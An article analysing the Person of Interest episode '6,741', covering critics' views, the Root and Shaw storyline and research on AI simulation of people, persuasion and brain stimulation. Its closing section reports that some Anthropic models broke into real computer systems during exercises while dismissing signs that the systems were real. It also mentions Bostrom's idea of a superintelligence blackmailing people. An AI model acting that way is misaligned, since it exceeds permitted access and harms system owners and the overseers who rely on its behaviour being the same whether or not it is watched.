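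All five made an exception for "6,741", mostly because of what it reveals about Shaw. Agard thought the device served the character, and that the episode was powerful because it was about her relationship with her teammates. SpoilerTV went furthest, arguing that a look inside Shaw's mind is worth more than anything she would actually do, since people rarely act on what they want. This defends the scenes with Root well, because Shaw hides her feelings and would probably never have called Root her safe place in ordinary life. It works less well for the rest, because earlier episodes had already established Shaw's skill at escaping and her readiness to die for her friends, and "If-Then-Else" had shown her stepping out of an elevator into gunfire.

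Some viewers also found the twist predictable. Church guessed it soon after Shaw met her friends again and felt he had seen too many similar episodes. A commenter at Doux Reviews worked it out when Reese agreed to attack Samaritan within hours of Shaw's return, which the real Reese would never do without planning, and was bored for the rest of the episode. CBS made the twist easier to guess during the original broadcast by running a trailer for the following week that showed Reese alive and well, which infuriated Doux Reviews' critic.

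Emily VanDerWerff of Vox had a more favourable view of the same problem. She used the term "schmuck bait" for plot turns that only a gullible viewer would expect to last. Audiences have become good at spotting these, so a series has to show that it is two steps ahead, and she thought "6,741" did. Her account fits the episode well, because a viewer can guess that Reese isn't really dead, and even that the whole escape is a simulation, without guessing that Shaw has been through it thousands of times. The number is in the title, but its meaning becomes clear only in the last scene. Mark thought the number's size saved the episode from being a mere reset, and Uproxx thought it made Shaw's fate worse than anything viewers had imagined.

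Whether the episode has stakes depends on what happens next, and most of these critics wrote before they knew. The objection is right about Reese and Greer, whose deaths change nothing, but wrong about Shaw. She remembers enough to stop trusting that the world around her is real, a doctor dies because of it, and she nearly dies herself. The confrontation in "Sotto Voce" repeats the last scene of the simulation with a real gun and the real Root, and it would make little sense to anyone who had not seen "6,741". The writers don't seem to have added these consequences afterwards to excuse the twist, because the production codes suggest that the crew made "QSO" just before "6,741".

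The later episodes are weaker on how long the damage lasts. Plageman had called Shaw's grasp on reality the pressing issue, but the next episode largely resolves it in one conversation. In the episode after that, her friends trust her to defend their safe house alongside Root, and the suspicion that Caviezel and Emerson described leads to very little. Someone who had experienced her own suicide 7,000 times would surely need more than two episodes to recover, but with 13 episodes left to finish the series, the writers probably didn't have time to show that.

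### A love scene in a simulation

Many viewers cared less about Reese's death than about Root and Shaw, whose first night together turned out to be part of the simulation. This was a sensitive matter because several American series had killed off lesbian and bisexual characters in early 2016, and viewers were protesting against the pattern, known as "bury your gays". Telltale TV praised "6,741" for reversing it, since Shaw had survived an apparent death and then survived shooting herself.

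An ecstatic review on Autostraddle, a website for queer women, admitted that dream sequences can feel cheap and exploitative, but argued that this one let the audience see all of a woman who normally shows only a fraction of what she wants. Mark would have preferred the sex scene to happen outside a simulation. One Autostraddle commenter suspected that a non-simulated scene had been "too much" for CBS. Another replied that the idea must have come from the writers, because it mirrored "If-Then-Else", where Shaw kisses Root before sacrificing herself. A third joked that both superintelligences were now writing romantic fan fiction about the couple, and that Samaritan's needed work.

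Plageman told IGN that the producers did not shy away from the relationship and would continue it in later episodes, which they did, though not for long. Fans were already asking when the real reunion would come when he and Nolan previewed "Sotto Voce" for TVLine, and Nolan warned them that it would be "short-lived". He later said that the writers had planned the course of Root's story since the second season. Root's real reunion with Shaw aired the evening before Root died, and on the night of her death Entertainment Weekly called her "TV's latest lesbian fatality" in a headline.

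## How the depiction compares with research on modelling and manipulating people

*Person of Interest* has a reputation for predicting AI developments early. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) lists some of its better guesses, including a gunfight over games consoles whose graphics chips the heroes need and a hostile AI that steals generators because it is short of energy. Nolan credits these details to his writers and to people he consulted, including Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He denies having any special ability to predict the future and says the pieces were "right there if you cared to look". In 2014 he was "pretty confident" that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, would emerge within ten years.

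Nolan also told Semafor that some AI researchers had taken ideas about memory from his work, but he meant his next series, *Westworld*. Its robots become conscious through "reveries", small habits tied to supposedly erased memories. Shaw's memory of earlier simulations is a similar idea, though Nolan didn't mention it.

Samaritan's treatment of Shaw is much more speculative than stolen generators. It involves predicting what one particular person will do, changing what she wants, and making her brain perceive a false world. Real research has progressed much further on some of these than on others.

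### Predicting one person

Researchers have had some success using language models to imitate real individuals, but mostly on questions that are easier than predicting whether Shaw would shoot her friends.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults, and have since redone the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each person filled in surveys and talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave the model the interview and survey answers and told it to answer further questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes, it matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers. Always picking the most popular answer would have scored 59.3 per cent, and a model given only a person's demographic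 details scored 60.4 per cent.

The model is best judged against how consistently people repeat their own answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time, less than seven points better than the model. If ordinary people change about one answer in five within a fortnight, the extra hour that pleased the doctor in "6,741" could easily be due to chance.

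Samaritan needs to predict actions, however, and the model did this badly. The participants also played five economic games for real money, which tested behaviour such as how much they would share and whether they would trust another player. Even with the interviews and surveys, the model's predictions were no closer than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, partly because it predicted more self-interested choices than people actually made. A model with that bias would be especially bad at predicting someone as self-sacrificing as Shaw.

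Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then had it imitate that person in 19 new studies, with questions such as how likely they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 when it had only demographic details and 0.734 when it had no information about the person. The correlation between people's answers and those of their imitations was about 0.20, roughly the same as between height and intelligence.

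Park and colleagues have answered part of this criticism. Their fullest simulations agree with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation only 64 per cent of the time, so they capture something individual. But by their estimate, the interviews directly answer about one in ten of the survey questions and give grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues instead put people in new situations, which is closer to what Samaritan does with Shaw.

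Questioning Shaw for longer might not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview, the accuracy of simulations built from interviews alone fell by only 2.3 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found diminishing returns in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which imitated 500 members of a German survey panel. By the ninth month, Lambert had probably long since learned most of what he could from asking Shaw about her past.

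Samaritan's advantage is that it has watched the same person face much the same choice thousands of times. The nearest scientific equivalent pools data from many people. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur improves predictions for people outside its training data and carries over to new tasks. Nobody knows how well it would do with 6,741 trials of one person, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test this.

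### Changing her mind

Greg Plageman told io9 in 2015 that people have long tried to alter the behaviour of animals, and that governments have tried to alter the behaviour of people. He was fascinated by the thought of "a being more intelligent than humans" doing the same to us. Researchers have since measured how well current AI systems can alter people's behaviour in conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved their ratings by almost 12 percentage points compared with people who had no such conversation. Among the participants surveyed again a month later, 36 to 42 per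 cent of the effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. Telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results support Greer's approach in simulation 7,054, where he argues from the evidence of an averted war. They are weaker evidence against the elaborate tailoring in "6,741", because the models had only details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for an opinion, while Samaritan knows that Shaw loves Root. Still, moving someone 12 points on a political survey question is a much smaller change than persuading a prisoner to change sides.

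Samaritan also needs Shaw to act, and people's opinions are a poor guide to whether they will act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to talk people into signing real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers don't know whether the result holds for harder decisions.

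If it does, it fits Shaw's behaviour quite well. In "6,741" she needs only a push to go after Greer, because she already wants to beat Samaritan, but Samaritan fails when it tries to get her to do something she opposes. A machine that can only push people where they already want to go could still cause a great deal of harm, but it would do better to recruit willing people than to spend nine months on Shaw.

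Nolan's fears are now closer to this research than to his episode. In a 2024 interview that Semafor quotes, he said AI's manipulation of social media and public sentiment was "going to be a disaster". Such manipulation would shift many people slightly, whereas Samaritan tries to turn one person completely.

### Putting a false world into her brain

The episode is furthest ahead of reality in its simulations. In October 2026 an American hospital announced that surgeons had fitted a third blind patient with an experimental implant whose 544 electrodes send signals directly to the part of the brain that handles sight. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that the implant's developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. The wearer can't read or recognize a face, so a simulated Root would appear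 to the wearer as a few spots of light. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is working on a similar device, and Musk said on 3 December that the first operation on a person was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

Artificial touch is similarly limited. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which electrodes gave people sensations of pressure, edges and movement on the skin. The sensations don't feel fully natural, and under continuous stimulation they can fade in less than a minute. Samaritan's simulations last most of an hour and include gunshots, surgery and sex.

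Samaritan would also have to block out the operating room and read Shaw's intentions, so that her simulated body moves when she wants it to. Existing implants allow a very small version of this exchange between brain and machine. Hu and colleagues describe implants that pick up signals from the brain's movement area while stimulating its touch area, so people can control a device and feel something back. One such system passes on what the sensors in a prosthetic hand detect.

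A much older and more suggestive precedent dates from 1934, when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied a weak current to the brain of a conscious 14-year-old girl. According to *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022), she cried out that a crowd of people was yelling at her for doing something wrong, and when he asked, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Surgeons have since reported similar flashbacks in about 112 patients.

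Penfield thought the current had set off a recording of the past. Sjöberg takes seriously the possibility that the current produces a vague sensation, which the patient's mind interprets, and that the patient mistakes this interpretation for a memory. The girl's electrode was next to the part of the brain that processes sound, so she may have heard a noise and imagined the family. In controlled tests, stimulating such regions while people try to remember something makes them more likely to "recognize" faces they haven't been shown, and doesn't improve their memory.

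If this explanation is correct, a machine might not have to simulate every detail of New York. It could give the brain prompts and let it invent the rest, as in the theory that Shaw's own mind supplies the simulated Root.

No surgeon can induce an experience like Shaw's on demand. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* covers 39 Alzheimer's patients in whom doctors tried 2,054 combinations of electrode position and current. Only 66, or about 3 per cent, produced a flashback. Patients can also tell that something odd is happening, and Samaritan's test would be over if Shaw did the same. A man quoted in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* felt himself floating outside his old elementary school and asked, "are they probing my brain?"

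### Would the simulated people be harmed?

If Samaritan simulated Reese and Root in enough detail, the simulations may themselves have been people, and their deaths in "6,741" may have harmed them even though the real Reese and Root weren't there.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the risks of advanced AI. Unlike most of the disasters in the book, it would happen inside the computer, where it might go unnoticed. Bostrom's argument assumes that a mind could exist in a computer as well as in a brain. A very detailed simulation of a person might then be conscious, and hurting it would be wrong for the same reasons that hurting a person is. A superintelligence would have a motive to create such simulations, possibly trillions of them, because it could learn about human psychology by watching how they react to invented situations.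 Once it had learned enough, it might delete them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. It might also threaten to mistreat them to blackmail people outside.

Someone who thinks only living brains can be conscious will reject the argument. For everyone else, the question is how detailed a simulation must be. Samaritan's Root only has to fool Shaw for a day, and imitating someone's behaviour well may not require reproducing their inner life. Park and colleagues' model matches most of a person's survey answers without simulating a brain. The simulated Finch's slip about Arthur Claypool doesn't suggest great depth either. And if Root comes from Shaw's imagination, she is probably no more a separate person than someone in a dream. The scenes between Greer and Lambert while Shaw is unconscious are more worrying, since they might mean the characters carry on when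 there is nobody to fool.

The argument is at least as much of a problem for the Machine, because it depends on how detailed a simulation is, whatever the reason for running it. The Machine knows its friends far better than Samaritan does, and it too simulates their deaths. Its best defence is that it simplifies its simulations, and a simulated Reese who speaks only in descriptions of his own dialogue probably isn't suffering much.

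Damien Williams discusses the Machine's simulations in Future Worth Thinking About's *Are You Being Watched?*, the text of a 2017 conference talk. Williams asks whether a detailed enough simulation is still just a simulation. If the people in it have inner lives and motives, and work by the same rules as the minds we already accept, Williams sees a case for calling them minds too. Williams cites "The Day the World Went Away", where Root and Shaw discuss how the Machine constantly models everyone it knows, and models them better the more it knows them. In "If-Then-Else", the Machine goes through its options in under a second, so Williams wonders how much it has simulated over the years it has been running.

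Williams also suggests that the whole series may be taking place in the Machine's memory, since it shows flashbacks as someone rewinding a digital archive. Every character would then be a simulation, including the Shaw who escapes in Johannesburg. Williams doubts that this would make their lives matter less, because people who can't reach the world outside have no other reality to compare with their own. This is close to Root's view that she and Shaw might as well be a symphony. It doesn't excuse Samaritan, because if simulated lives matter as much as any others, so do the thousands of simulated deaths it has caused.

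### Machines in simulations

People now put real AI systems in simulated settings to see how they behave. The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed this, but on closer study it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards dismissing signs that the systems were real. Anthropic doesn't mention Shaw, but the incidents are comparable to "QSO", in which she kills a doctor because she thinks he is simulated. She had much more reason to believe this, after more than 7,000 simulations. Anthropic then recreated one of the incidents in an actual simulation, where two newer models did harm less often, and only after stating that the setting was simulated.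 It is cautious about what this shows about their behaviour in the real world.
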